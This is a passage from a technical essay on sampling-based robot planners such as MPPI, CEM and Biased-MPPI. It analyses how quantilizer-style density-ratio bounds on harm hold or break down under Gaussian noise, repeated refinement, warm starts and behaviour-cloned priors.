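| Draws candidates from it every time, weights them by cost alone | Proposal and reference | Noise around a learned policy's plan, in Im and colleagues' comparison |
| Draws candidates from it, divides the weights by its density | Proposal only | Noise around the current plan, in Banker and colleagues |
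| Uses it for the first round only | Starting point | Human hand movements, in Mohan and colleagues |

The second row comes from a method that Im and colleagues criticize. At every update, it centres the samples on a learned policy's plan and so discards the planner's previous correction. When the policy is wrong for the task, the planner can't correct for it, even with more samples. Im and colleagues prefer to sample around the current plan and add a penalty α‖V − U_p‖² to the cost, where U_p is the policy's plan and this α is the penalty's weight. Inside the exponential, the penalty becomes a Gaussian density around U_p with variance λ/(2α), so the policy still acts as part of the reference.

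The weight of the penalty determines how much protection remains. If U_p is the careful 20 cm swing and the penalty corresponds to a 5 cm standard deviation, repeated updates settle on a 10 cm swing, which clears the glass. With a quarter of that weight, they settle on a 4 cm swing, which breaks it. Im and colleagues want the planner to be able to escape a bad policy. Someone who trusts the policy more than the cost would want the planner to stay close to the policy, and the same formula allows either, depending on the weight.

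### Two steps that lose the density-ratio bound

Even with the right reference and perfect weights, standard MPPI doesn't keep the 1/Z bound, because the bound applies to F* and the planner replaces F* with a Gaussian.

In the swing example with the human reference, 1/Z is about 77, so F* makes no plan more than about 77 times as likely as the human reference does. MPPI fits F* with a Gaussian that has a mean of 10 cm and keeps the 5 cm spread. The ratio of this Gaussian's density to the reference's is exp(6 − 0.4v), which grows without limit as the swing moves toward the glass and beyond it. KL divergence does not reveal this problem, since the fitted Gaussian is 2.0 nats from the reference, slightly closer than F* at 2.1.

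| Event | Reference | F* | Fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing under 6 cm | 0.26% | 13% | 21% |
| Swing of 10 cm or more to the far side | 1 in a billion | 8 in a billion | 32,000 in a billion |

The first row exceeds the bound, since 21% is about 83 times the reference's figure. The second row is worse if a lamp stands 10 cm to the far side. People almost never reach there, and F* avoids it too because the cost function penalizes such a swing as much as one of 10 cm to the near side. The fitted Gaussian reaches there 32,000 times as often as people do, only because its mean has moved while its width has stayed the same. The density ratio between any two Gaussians with the same spread and different means is unbounded. If the reference gives some plans no probability, even the fitted Gaussian's KL divergence from it is infinite, because the Gaussian gives those plans some probability.

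The second loss occurs when the planner executes the weighted average instead of a draw. In the earlier example of paths on both sides of the glass, suppose half the people pass 20 cm to the left and half 20 cm to the right, with the same 5 cm spread. They hit the glass 0.26% of the time, a plan drawn from F* would hit it 13% of the time, and the average plan would hit it every time. Honda warns of this *mode-averaging*, in which a vehicle steers into an obstacle instead of committing to one side.

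Honda lists two kinds of remedy. In the first, the planner groups the candidates into clusters, averages within each cluster and executes the best-scoring average. In the second, it minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which favours a single mode but requires iteration because it has no closed-form solution. Either would probably save the glass here, but the bound still wouldn't hold, because the planner would be executing a plan it computed rather than one it sampled.

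Drawing a plan from F* keeps the bound. *Control-Gibbs Distribution* (Shi, 2026) treats this draw as a goal in itself and contrasts it with MPPI, which aims only for the mean. If the planner executes the first action of the drawn plan and then replans, the bound still covers that action, because summing both sides of f*(V) ≤ h(V)/Z over all possible later actions gives the same inequality for the first one.

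The draw is difficult to make. Shi uses Langevin sampling, which repeatedly takes a step downhill in cost and adds noise. It requires derivatives of the cost and the dynamics, which MPPI was designed to avoid. Shi proves that the result approaches the target in Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A small Wasserstein distance doesn't limit density ratios either, because moving a tiny amount of probability into a region that had almost none can make the ratio there very large while barely changing the distance. Picking one of the existing candidates at random, with MPPI's weights as the probabilities, takes less computation. If the candidates come from the reference, the finite-sample bound from the previous section applies to this choice.

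### Biased-MPPI

Trevisan and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Biased-MPPI*, rederived the method so that engineers could sample from any distribution they liked. They wanted to include suggestions from several existing controllers, such as one that brakes. The ratio h/g made this difficult, because it can cause numerical trouble and is awkward to compute for a mixture of controllers. They removed it by adding a term to the cost:

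S̃(V) = S(V) + λ log(h(V)/g(V)).

Putting S̃ into the formula for f* gives h exp(−S/λ) × g/h = g exp(−S/λ), so the old reference h cancels. In the lower bound, the penalty changes from KL(F‖H) to KL(F‖G), and the weights reduce to the cost factor. The planner's sampling distribution is now its reference. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that this biases the solution toward the sampling distribution, and accept the bias in exchange for flexibility.

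Williams and colleagues had also drawn fewer than 1% of their candidates from noise around zero, so that the car could recover after a hard knock. They noted that these candidates don't bias the estimate if they are given the proper importance weight. These extra candidates change only the proposal, whereas those in Biased-MPPI change the reference.

At every step, Biased-MPPI takes one plan from each controller and draws the rest from a Gaussian around the previous plan. With K candidates, each controller's plan therefore makes up 1/K of the reference, a share that shrinks as K grows. This fits the results of Trevisan and Alonso-Mora's simulations of four boats in an Amsterdam canal, with 50 runs for each sample count. With 50 candidates, Biased-MPPI had no collisions but 10 deadlocks, possibly because of the braking controller. At each higher count, it had at most one deadlock and zero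 to three collisions. Standard sampling had 16 collisions with 50 candidates and three to six with more.

In another test, a real robot was driving toward a goal when a box landed in its path. Standard MPPI sampled only plans that hit the box, and collided six times in about ten runs. Biased-MPPI had a plan from a braking controller among its 300 candidates and never collided. Avoiding the collision also depended on the cost function, which included a large penalty for coming near the box. Without that penalty, braking would have scored worse than driving on, because it leaves the robot further from its goal, and the colliding plans would have received more weight.

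The braking plan could go from a 1-in-300 share to nearly all of the weight. A reckless plan could do the same if the cost didn't penalize what was wrong with it, and the derivation doesn't require the controllers to be safe. One of the boats' controllers commanded a large thrust. An engineer could instead supply plans recorded from careful people, and Biased-MPPI would make them part of its reference. But most of the candidates, and so most of the reference, would still be Gaussian noise around the planner's previous plan.

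## How safe Gaussian noise is as a reference distribution

If the reference distribution is Gaussian noise, every bound on harm is a multiple of the harm a robot would do by executing commands drawn from that noise. That harm may be negligible or almost certain, depending on the surroundings, the centre of the noise and the effect of each command. The simplest case is one round of sampling from fixed noise, because repeated updates move the centre.

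### The case for noise

Gaussian noise has an exactly known density. Williams and colleagues write it as a product over time steps, so it can be evaluated for any plan. The density of human behaviour has to be estimated from recordings, and the estimate is least accurate for rare plans.

Samples of noise are also quick to simulate. The planner on Williams and colleagues' car simulates 48,000 plans a second, so in about a minute it could collect the three million harmless draws needed to support a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of harm. However, this would only detect harms that the simulator represents and that somebody has written a test for. Running three million 2.5-second plans on a real car would take 87 days, and the result would only apply to situations like those in the trials.

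Some noise is already present in the machine. Williams and colleagues assume that the car's servomotors carry out steering and throttle commands with a Gaussian error, so noise of that size around a plan describes what the car would do if it tried to follow the plan. Engineers may also add artificial noise to help the search, but the servomotor error doesn't justify that extra noise.

The main safety argument for Gaussian noise is that it rarely produces elaborate behavior. Consider a plan of 50 numbers, such as ten steps for an arm with five joints, with independent noise in each number. Suppose one harm requires all 50 numbers to fall in narrow bands, each with probability 0.1, while knocking over a glass requires only three to do so. A plan drawn from the noise then causes the first harm with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ and knocks over the glass with probability 10⁻³.

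| Harm | Numbers that must fall in their bands | Probability under noise | Upper limit after a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | 50 | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Bump | 3 | 10⁻³ | 10% |

A 0.01-quantilizer can increase a harm's probability up to 100-fold. A bump with a 0.1% probability under the reference distribution reaches 10% only if every plan that causes it ranks in the best 1% by cost. If bumps are unrelated to cost, their probability stays at 0.1%.

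A real bump can usually happen in several ways. If any of the five joints can cause it by staying in its band for three consecutive steps anywhere in the plan, noise produces the bump 3.6% of the time, and a 28-fold increase in that probability could make it certain. Elaborate harms can also happen in different ways, but even 10²⁰ ways would only raise the total probability to 10⁻³⁰.

Useful behaviour is also elaborate. A humanoid robot that received random motor commands would mostly twitch on the floor, whatever its task. If a task needs each of ten numbers to fall in a band of probability 0.1, one plan in ten billion succeeds, so a quantilizer needs a q of about 10⁻¹⁰ to succeed reliably. At that setting, the elaborate harm still has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁰, but the bound no longer limits the probability of the bump. Noise can therefore protect against elaborate harms under strong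 optimization, but it protects against clumsy ones only when the optimization is too weak for precise work.

### Counting the planner's choice in bits

One argument against quantilizers measures this optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. According to this argument, a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of choice, or about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

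To see why, imagine a long list of plans drawn at random from the reference. On average, one in every 1/q plans is in the best fraction q, so the position of the first such plan is usually at most a few times 1/q. An optimizer can identify the plan by that position, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant. Conversely, suppose every plan with an n-bit description has probability about 2⁻ⁿ under the reference. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ then chooses a plan that scores at least as well as the best one with an n-bit description.

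Critics conclude that quantilization is no safer than giving a powerful optimizer a very narrow output channel. A short message can do great damage if it selects a dangerous program.

Under noise in motor commands, a plan with a short description can still be extremely unlikely, so the converse step fails. For example, "keep all 50 numbers near 1.5" is a short description, but if each number has a 0.1 probability of being near enough, only one draw in 10⁵⁰ will fit it on average. The step is more plausible if random actions can write and run computer programs, since short programs are then relatively likely.

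How much each bit achieves also depends on the reference. Suppose the reference is people steering a robot by joystick, and they make coffee in half their attempts. Two bits, or q = 0.25, are then enough to make coffee every time if the objective ranks successful attempts first. If the reference is motor noise, two bits only select the best quarter of random movements, few if any of which would make coffee.

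The argument also compares performance, and two agents that perform equally well can do different amounts of harm. The density-ratio bound of 1/q still holds if the bits are used to select from a fresh random list of 1/q plans, because the optimizer is then a best-of-n sampler. If the bits encode instructions in a programming language, the rarity of a harm under the reference gives no protection.

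Counting bits is still useful for comparing harms. Producing the harm with 50 bands from noise takes about 166 bits of selection, and producing the bump takes about ten. For the touch-sensing arm with 84 numbers per plan, the factor 1/Z was 4.4 trillion, or 42 bits, which is enough to guarantee any harm that requires up to twelve such bands.

### What zero control does

Williams and colleagues call zero control a natural centre for optimization because it has the lowest control cost. That reason concerns effort and has no direct connection to damage.

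AI safety researchers have examined inaction as a default in work on *impact regularizers*, which penalize an agent for changing the world relative to some baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that doing nothing is often safe for a cleaning robot but would probably crash a car on a highway. The same could happen when an agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving. An expert could write a safe default policy instead, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. The paper calls designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

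The 2023 review *Low impact agency* discusses a self-driving car about to enter a curve. At 72 km/h in a bend with a 100-metre radius, a car that goes straight is two metres off course after one second and nearly twelve metres after 2.5 seconds.

The review also warns that a comparison with inaction needs a horizon long enough to include delayed effects. A drone that cuts its motors 50 metres up falls about 31 metres in 2.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. A planner with a 2.5-second horizon would predict no crash, even though the drone would hit the ground less than a second later.

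What zero control does also depends on how the engineer encodes the actions.

| What the action numbers set | What happens at zero |
|---|---|
| Torque at an arm's joints | The arm sags under its own weight |
| Speed of an arm's joints | The arm stops |
| Position of an arm's joints | The arm moves to its zero pose, through anything in the way |
| Thrust of a drone's motors | The drone falls |
| Thrust above or below hovering | The drone hovers |

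Even where the zero action is safe, random actions around it may not be. A cleaning robot that is harmless when still may knock over a vase when its motors receive random commands. But the reference needs some noise, because one that always did nothing would give every other plan probability zero, and a planner with any density-ratio bound could never move.

### Noise around a given plan

The reference can instead centre on a plan the engineer trusts. In the swing example, the hand needs 6 cm to clear the glass, and the chance that a single draw hits the glass depends on both the reference's centre and its spread.

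| Centre of the noise | Spread 2 cm | Spread 5 cm | Spread 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful swing, 20 cm | 1 in 800 billion | 0.26% | 8% |
| Straight reach, 0 cm | 99.9% | 88% | 73% |

Reducing the spread makes noise safer around a safe plan and more harmful around a harmful one. The noise contains no information about the glass. If somebody moved the glass into the path of the 20 cm swing, or a person stepped into it, careful people would take a different route, but noise centred on the old swing would still produce motions that hit the glass or the person. A rate of harm that an engineer measures in one room may therefore be wrong after somebody rearranges the furniture.

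Gaussian noise can provide a useful guarantee if the engineer knows how far the robot can depart from the plan without causing harm. Suppose a 50-number plan is harmless as long as each number stays within a certain margin. If the margin is three standard deviations, independent noise exceeds it somewhere in 13% of draws, so a bound of 100 times that probability is above 100% and therefore useless. If the margin is five standard deviations, the probability is 0.003%, and a 100-fold increase raises it to only 0.3%.

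Some tracking controllers come with a proven margin of this kind. An engineer can also clamp the noise so that every sampled number stays within its margin. The weighted average of the samples then stays within it too, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers averaged. With the noise clamped, safety comes entirely from the margin, and the shape of the noise hardly affects it.

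Williams and colleagues introduced their parameter α, which moves the centre of the reference distribution from zero toward the current plan, for a different reason. They wanted to set the temperature λ and the penalty on control effort separately, because with the reference centred at zero, lowering the temperature also weakened the penalty. With α, the strength of the penalty is λ(1 − α). Values of α near one discourage changes to the plan and give smoother motion. They also change the default from applying no control to continuing the current plan, which helps if a car's plan already follows the curve but not if it leads toward a pedestrian.

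### When one action does a lot

Motor noise is unlikely to produce elaborate harm because each number controls only a small movement. Picking up a kettle, carrying it across the kitchen and pouring it over someone's hand takes many coordinated commands. But if the robot chooses uniformly at random from ten ready-made skills, one of which pours the kettle, it will pour the kettle one time in ten, because the engineer who wrote that skill has already coordinated the commands.

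Software agents have the same problem. A destructive shell command can be as short as eight characters. Random typing on 50 equally likely keys produces a given eight-character string about once in 39 trillion attempts. If the agent instead picks at random from a menu of 100 commands that includes the destructive one, it runs that command once in 100 attempts.

Learned latent codes fall between motor commands and skills. In Mohan and colleagues' system for robot hands, a random latent action should produce movement closer to a coordinated grasp than a twitch. Random draws are therefore more likely to do something useful, which makes the search efficient, but an action that causes accidental harm is also likely to be more capable. An estimate of harm from noise in motor commands doesn't apply to noise of the same size in a latent code.

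### How designers shape the noise

Most MPPI papers choose the noise for performance. Honda describes the ideal prior as a narrow one centred near a low-cost plan, because the planner then needs fewer samples. If that plan goes through the glass, following this advice gives the straight reach with a 2 cm spread, which is the worst entry in the table for the swing example.

The spread of the noise can also change which plan is best. Honda retells an example from the physicist Bert Kappen, in which a spider can get to the other side of a pond by crossing a narrow bridge or walking around. A sober spider should take the bridge, but a drunk one, whose steps are noisy, may do better to walk around. Wide noise can therefore make a planner more cautious, but only if its cost function penalizes falling into the water as well as distance.

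Designers often correlate the noise over time, because independent noise makes a robot's commands jerky. Honda lists several ways to do this, including *coloured noise* (which suppresses rapid changes), smooth curves through a few random points, and Gaussian processes. Correlation makes sustained movement in one direction much more likely. Suppose a hand moves sideways by a random amount at each of twelve steps, with a standard deviation of 2 cm per step, and a jug stands 20 cm to its right. With independent steps, the hand ends up at least that far to the right in 0.2% of draws. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, it does so in 16%, even though the distribution of each step is unchanged.

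Some tasks need smooth, sustained commands. *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested five versions of MPPI on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to swing upright because the motor was too weak to lift it in one go. Only the paper's own method succeeded from all seven starting speeds. The other versions failed because they didn't apply enough torque during the swings.

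Kim and colleagues' method samples rates of change rather than actions, and adds each rate, multiplied by the time step, to the corresponding action in the previous plan. Rates of zero therefore leave that plan unchanged. The engineer sets the spread of the rates from the physical limit on how fast the input can change, partly to protect the actuators. Another cost penalizes differences between successive actions. Inside the exponential, this cost acts as part of the reference and favours smooth plans. Kim and colleagues justify these choices by citing smoothness, agility and wear on the machine.

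Some designers replace the Gaussian with a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are more common. Honda explains that this lets the planner find distant solutions while most samples stay close to promising ones. A Gaussian draw lands more than five standard deviations from the mean about once in 1.7 million draws. If one draw in ten instead comes from a Gaussian three times as wide, values that far from the mean occur about once in 100 draws. An engineer who calculated the risk for the original Gaussian would have to recalculate it for the new distribution.

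Actuator limits also change the reference distribution. Williams and colleagues clamp any command outside the allowed range to the nearest limit, and treat the clamping as part of the vehicle's dynamics. If the limit is one standard deviation from zero, 16% of throttle commands come out at the maximum. Tripling the standard deviation to search more widely raises this to 37%, and raises the chance of full throttle for three consecutive steps from 0.4% to 5%. Clamping doesn't make full throttle safe, but it leaves the density-ratio bound intact because it maps each draw to the same command under both distributions.

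Among the methods Honda surveys for adapting the prior to the observed costs, one by Tao and colleagues uses safety to set the prior's mean and spread. It relies on *stochastic control barrier functions*, which limit the probability that a system enters states an engineer has marked as unsafe. The method can therefore keep the noise away from the glass only if someone has marked hitting it as unsafe.

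## How refinement and replanning move the reference away from where it began

The probabilities of harm calculated for Gaussian noise apply to one round of sampling from a fixed distribution. Many planners run several rounds before each action, and each round samples around the previous round's result. They then reuse the finished plan at the next time step. A planner that starts from safe behaviour can therefore end far from it, even if every update is small.

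### Each round as a limited step

A *trust region* is a limit on how far an optimizer may move in one update. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*, build a planner on this idea. In each round, they look for the distribution with the lowest expected cost whose KL divergence from the previous round's distribution is at most ε. If no other limit is active, the answer is

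f_{j+1}(V) ∝ f_j(V) exp(−S(V)/η),

where f_j is the distribution in round j and η is a number that the algorithm computes from ε. A tighter limit gives a larger η. This is MPPI's weighting rule with η as the temperature. An engineer using standard MPPI picks the temperature and accepts whatever KL divergence results, whereas Walker and colleagues pick the divergence and compute the temperature. In simulations of swinging up a pole on a cart and reversing a truck with a trailer, their planner reached low costs faster than a heuristic version of MPPI when samples and rounds were scarce.

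In *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019) reach a similar view using the theory of repeated decisions under changing losses. They show that MPPI is a special case of a general update that balances the slope of the cost against a divergence from the previous plan. According to *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025), the update becomes MPPI when the divergence uses the Fisher matrix, which measures how much a change in a distribution's parameters changes the distribution.

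CEM instead limits each step by keeping the best fraction ρ of the samples, which amounts to running a ρ-quantilizer on the previous round's distribution. Before CEM refits the Gaussian, no plan is more than 1/ρ times as likely as it was a round earlier, and the KL divergence from the previous round's distribution is log(1/ρ), or 2.3 nats for the best 10%.

Both methods measure each step from the previous round's distribution, which has already moved, so they limit the length of each step but not the total distance from the start.

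### How the rounds add up

Suppose that a planner could reweight its distribution exactly, without approximating it by a Gaussian. One round at temperature λ turns the reference h into a distribution proportional to h(V) exp(−S(V)/λ). The next round multiplies by the same exponential again, so after J rounds

f_J(V) ∝ h(V) exp(−J·S(V)/λ).

J rounds of refinement at temperature λ produce the same weights as a single round at temperature λ/J. For the three routes past the glass, four rounds at λ = 1 produce the weights for λ = 0.25, at which the averaged plan hit the glass.

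*Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (2026) proves that if the prior gives appreciable probability to plans near the lowest-cost one, a low enough temperature brings the cost of MPPI's plan close to the minimum. A falling temperature is therefore useful for control, but it also means that, after enough rounds, the reference hardly affects the choice among the plans it makes possible.

Selection compounds in the same way. If CEM could keep exactly the best fraction ρ in each round without changing the survivors' relative probabilities, J rounds would leave the best ρ^J of the reference. Ten rounds that each keep the best 10% would leave one plan in ten billion. The result would be a quantilizer with q = 10⁻¹⁰, whose bound allows a harm to be up to ten billion times as likely as under the reference.

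Higuera and colleagues' touch-sensing arm kept five of 36 plans in each of ten rounds. Exact selection at that rate would leave about one plan in 370 million, although the planner simulates only 360. If it instead drew all 360 from the starting distribution and executed the best, no harm could become more than 360 times as likely as it was under that distribution. Both procedures need the same number of simulations, so the sample count is a poor guide to how strongly a planner selects when it refines its distribution.

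### When the same plan can score differently

The ρ^J result assumes that a plan gets the same cost every time the planner simulates it. This assumption fails if the world model is stochastic. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that CEM then optimizes a quantile of the score rather than its average.

For example, suppose a steady reach always costs 3, while a fast reach costs 0 one time in five and 10 otherwise, for an average of 8. Half the plans in the batch are steady and half are fast. The fast reaches that cost 0 make up the best 10% of the batch, so if CEM keeps that fraction, the next round samples only fast reaches.

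Goschin and colleagues propose a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the average instead. Goschin, Littman and Ackley prove a related result for evolutionary algorithms in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*. In an idealized infinite population, selecting candidates in proportion to their scores optimizes the expected score, whereas keeping only the best optimizes order statistics. If the score in the example is ten minus the cost, proportional selection raises the share of steady reaches from 50% to 78% after one round and 92% after two.

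MPPI can also favour risky plans, because its exponential weights give low-cost samples the most influence. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* notes that a closely related objective resembles risk-seeking control, although engineers usually prefer controllers that avoid risk. The fast reaches get 80% of the weight at λ = 1 and 40% at λ = 10, where the steady reaches get the rest.

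Noise in the scores doesn't loosen the ratio bound for one round of CEM, because the quantilizer proof holds for any ranking of the plans, including one that depends on luck. But it does change which plans become as much more likely as the bound allows. A robot that plans this way would tend toward erratic movements that occasionally give excellent results, and these may well do more unmodelled harm than steady ones.

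### What refitting a Gaussian changes

Real planners approximate the exact distribution. After each round, CEM fits a Gaussian to the surviving samples, which can place new samples where the starting distribution had almost none. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) proves that, for a family of distributions that includes Gaussians, CEM with suitable step sizes still steadily improves the quantile it optimizes.

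How far refitting departs from exact selection depends on what happens to the spread. Consider a plan consisting of one number, a standard Gaussian as the starting distribution, and a cost that falls in a straight line as the number rises. With unlimited samples, ten rounds that each keep the best 10% have these results:

| Method | Distance moved, in starting standard deviations | Final standard deviation | KL divergence from start | Largest density ratio |
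|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact selection | 6.5 | 0.15 | 23 nats | 10 billion |
| Refit mean and spread | 3.0 | 0.0001 | 13 nats | 610,000 |
| Refit mean only | 17.5 | 1 | 154 nats | No limit |

Full refitting moves the reference less far than exact selection does. Each round shifts the mean by about 1.75 current standard deviations but also shrinks the spread to 41% of its previous value, so the steps soon become tiny. Engineers call this *premature convergence* and try to prevent it because the search stops before it reaches the best plans. Walker and colleagues explain that many CEM planners blend the new mean with the old one to slow the shrinking. Holding the spread fixed prevents it and can improve the search, but it also removes an accidental limit on how far the planner goes.

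Standard MPPI also keeps its spread fixed. With a linear cost of slope −c and noise of standard deviation σ, exact reweighting gives the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by σ²c/λ, so the Gaussian approximation is exact. The KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats per round.

The planner PRISM uses 30 rounds. If each round moves the mean one standard deviation in the same direction, the mean ends 30 standard deviations from where it began. The KL divergence between the final and starting distributions is then 30²/2 = 450 nats, although the divergences of the individual rounds add up to only 15. Half of the planner's samples would lie in a region that the starting distribution reaches about once in 10¹⁹⁷ draws.

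With a fixed spread, J steps of ε nats each in the same direction end J²ε nats from the start. Staying within 5 nats of the start over 30 such rounds therefore requires limiting each round to about 0.006 nats, and even that gives only the weaker kind of protection a KL limit provides.

Walker and colleagues' optional second constraint has a further effect. It sets a minimum *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the samples are, and it changes the update to

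f_{j+1}(V) ∝ f_j(V)^(η/(η+κ)) exp(−S(V)/(η+κ)),

where κ is zero when the constraint is inactive. Any positive κ raises the old density to a power below one, which flattens it. If the power is 0.9 in every round, the starting density enters the thirtieth round's result with a power of only 0.04. If η and κ stayed constant, the rounds would approach exp(−S(V)/κ), provided that this has a finite total, and the starting distribution would drop out completely. The constraint keeps the search broad, but it doesn't keep the search near human behaviour.

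### Anchoring the reference

To limit its total distance from the original distribution, a planner has to keep penalizing that distance. Williams and colleagues' parameter α, which centres the reference on α times the current plan, controls how much of this penalty remains.

The linear cost shows what α does over many rounds. Let u_n be the mean after n rounds. The reference for the next round has mean αu_n, and reweighting by the cost adds σ²c/λ:

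u_{n+1} = αu_n + σ²c/λ.

For α below one, the mean settles where the next round no longer changes it:

u* = σ²c/(λ(1 − α)) = σ²c/γ, with γ = λ(1 − α).

Williams and colleagues introduce γ as the control-cost parameter. In this example it is also the temperature that matters for safety, because minimizing expected cost plus γ times the KL divergence from zero-mean noise gives the same u*. Lowering γ weakens the penalty for moving away from that noise distribution, even if λ stays the same.

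The next table assumes that the cost adds one standard deviation per round.

| α | Where the mean settles | KL divergence from noise around zero | Rounds to get 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 standard deviation | 0.5 nats | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 nats | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 nats | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5,000 nats | 230 |
| 1 | Nowhere | No limit | – |

Setting α to 0.9 permits ten times the shift and a hundred times the divergence. An engineer might miss this in a test of only a few rounds, because the mean takes 22 rounds to move most of the way. At α = 1, which Honda presents as standard MPPI, each round adds another standard deviation to the shift for as long as the cost keeps falling.

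An engineer could keep the planner close to human behaviour by centring the reference on the human plan plus α times the current plan's departure from it. In the swing example, where careful people swing 20 cm on average and λ is 1, repeated rounds settle at 20(1 − α)/(2 − α) cm. The hand swings 10 cm with α = 0, 6.7 cm with α = 0.5, and 1.8 cm with α = 0.9, which hits the glass. The average plan swings more than the 6 cm needed to miss the glass only if α is below about 0.57.

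### Warm starts carry the drift forward

Most planners use a *warm start*, starting each decision from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step and with a new last action. Consecutive planning problems share every action except the first and last, as Wagener and colleagues point out, so reusing the previous plan saves most of the computation. If a planner instead ran one round and discarded the result, the reference would move very little from where it began.

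An action therefore goes through many updates before the robot executes it. The plans for Williams and colleagues' car have 100 steps, covering 2.5 seconds at 40 steps a second. With one update per step, an action goes through about 100 updates as it moves from the end of the plan to the front. If each update shifts one component of the action by a tenth of a standard deviation in the same direction, that component ends ten standard deviations from where it began. Its divergence is then 50 nats, although the divergence from any single update is only 0.005 nats. This applies to α = 1; a smaller α would limit the shift.

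The drift also depends on how the planner fills in the last action. Walker and colleagues copy the previous last action, so the new one starts with all of its neighbour's accumulated drift. They also keep the best plans from the previous round and move them forward to the next time step. With α = 1 and a cost that always favours the same direction, the drift could then continue past 100 updates. In practice, it stops at an actuator limit or where the cost stops falling, which is the optimum the reference should have kept the planner away from.

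The theory behind such planners favors this movement. Wagener and colleagues measure performance by *dynamic regret*, the difference between the planner's total cost and the cost of the best decision for each moment. A planner with low regret follows the optimum of the cost function as it moves. They caution that low regret doesn't guarantee good performance on the real system, since the planning objective may itself be poor. An objective that omits the glass is one example.

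Warm starts don't have to move the reference. If the weights include the density-ratio correction, the old plan only sets the centre of the proposal, and careful human behaviour can remain the reference.

### Bounds over many decisions

Departures from the reference can also compound across decisions, even when the planner returns to the same reference before each one. Suppose that pouring a kettle over someone's hand takes ten decisions in a row, each with probability 0.1 under the reference, so that the whole sequence has a probability of one in ten billion. A 0.1-quantilizer can make any of these decisions ten times as likely, so applying one at each decision could make the whole sequence certain. A single 0.1-quantilizer that chose among whole sequences could raise the probability to at most one in a billion.

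If each of N decisions has a density-ratio bound of C, a particular sequence can become up to C^N times as likely. Williams and colleagues' car makes 2,400 decisions a minute, so even a bound of 1.01 per decision would allow a factor of more than 20 billion over a minute of driving.

Harm doesn't compound like this when each decision carries a separate risk and doesn't affect later situations. The total expected harm then stays within C times the reference's total, however many decisions there are. Taylor studied this case, using independent games whose harms add up. The kettle is different because the early decisions look harmless and matter only through their effect on later ones.

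Carey avoids the problem in his theory by treating a whole policy, meaning a rule for acting throughout the task, as one action. This gives the quantilizer a single bound for the whole task but leaves it much less room to optimize. A planner that quantilized each of 100 decisions separately would need a q of about 0.955 each time to keep the overall factor at 100, so it could discard only about the worst 4.5% of its options at each decision.

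Choosing among complete sequences doesn't recover much of the lost performance. In 100 independent games whose scores each have a standard deviation of one, using a 0.01-quantilizer in each game gains 2.67 per game on average. Using one 0.01-quantilizer over all the games gains only 0.27 per game, because the average score over 100 games varies much less than the score in a single game. This helps explain why Taylor found, as MIRI reports, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

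A *quantilal policy* is one reply to this problem. It applies to a *Markov decision process*, an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The method assumes that unknown harm consists of a non-negative penalty for each state, added up over time with less weight on the distant future. A quantilal policy maximizes

expected reward − η × (largest ratio of state frequencies),

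where each ratio compares how often the policy visits a state with how often the reference policy does, and η sets the price of departing from the reference. The frequencies use the same weights over time as the penalties.

Because the ratio concerns states rather than sequences of actions, it doesn't multiply with every decision. If people have their hand where the glass stands 0.1% of the time, and the largest ratio is ten, the robot has its hand there at most 1% of the time, however many decisions it makes. Like an ordinary quantilizer, the policy still generally has to use randomness.

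In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2018) proves that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Her proof covers problems with a finite list of states and known probabilities of moving between them, whereas a robot arm moves through a continuum. The state also has to record everything that determines the harm, which can make the problem very large. If the damage from pouring the kettle depends on ten yes-or-no facts about earlier events, recording them can multiply the number of states by 1,024. A designer also has to know which facts to record, which is hard for unforeseen harms.

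## Behaviour-cloned priors in planners

Recordings of people contain information about how a careful person moves, which noise in motor commands does not. In *behaviour cloning*, an engineer trains a network to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. The trained network, called a *policy*, can guide a planner's sampling. The demonstrator can also be the planner itself, as in POPLIN (2019), where the networks learn to copy actions that the planner chose. *A Simple Decentralized Cross-Entropy Method* (2022) describes two versions of POPLIN. In POPLIN-A, a network outputs the mean of the Gaussian from which the planner samples actions. POPLIN-P searches over the network's parameters, starting from the trained values.

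The safety of a planner with a cloned prior depends on whose behaviour the prior copies and on whether the planner uses the prior as a reference, a proposal or only a starting point.

### A cloned policy that proposes every candidate

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, built a planner called MBOP that learns entirely from the logs of an existing controller. They train a world model, a cloned policy and a value network, which estimates the reward that will follow the end of a plan. At each decision, MBOP goes through these steps:

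1. Query the cloned policy for an action in the current simulated state, and add Gaussian noise to it.
2. Mix the result with the matching action from the previous plan, giving the old action a share β.
3. Predict the next state with the world model, and return to step 1 until the plan reaches the horizon.
4. Repeat this for 100 to 1,000 plans, and average them with weights exp(κR), where R is a plan's predicted reward plus the value network's estimate.
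5. Execute the first action of the average, and keep the rest for the next decision.

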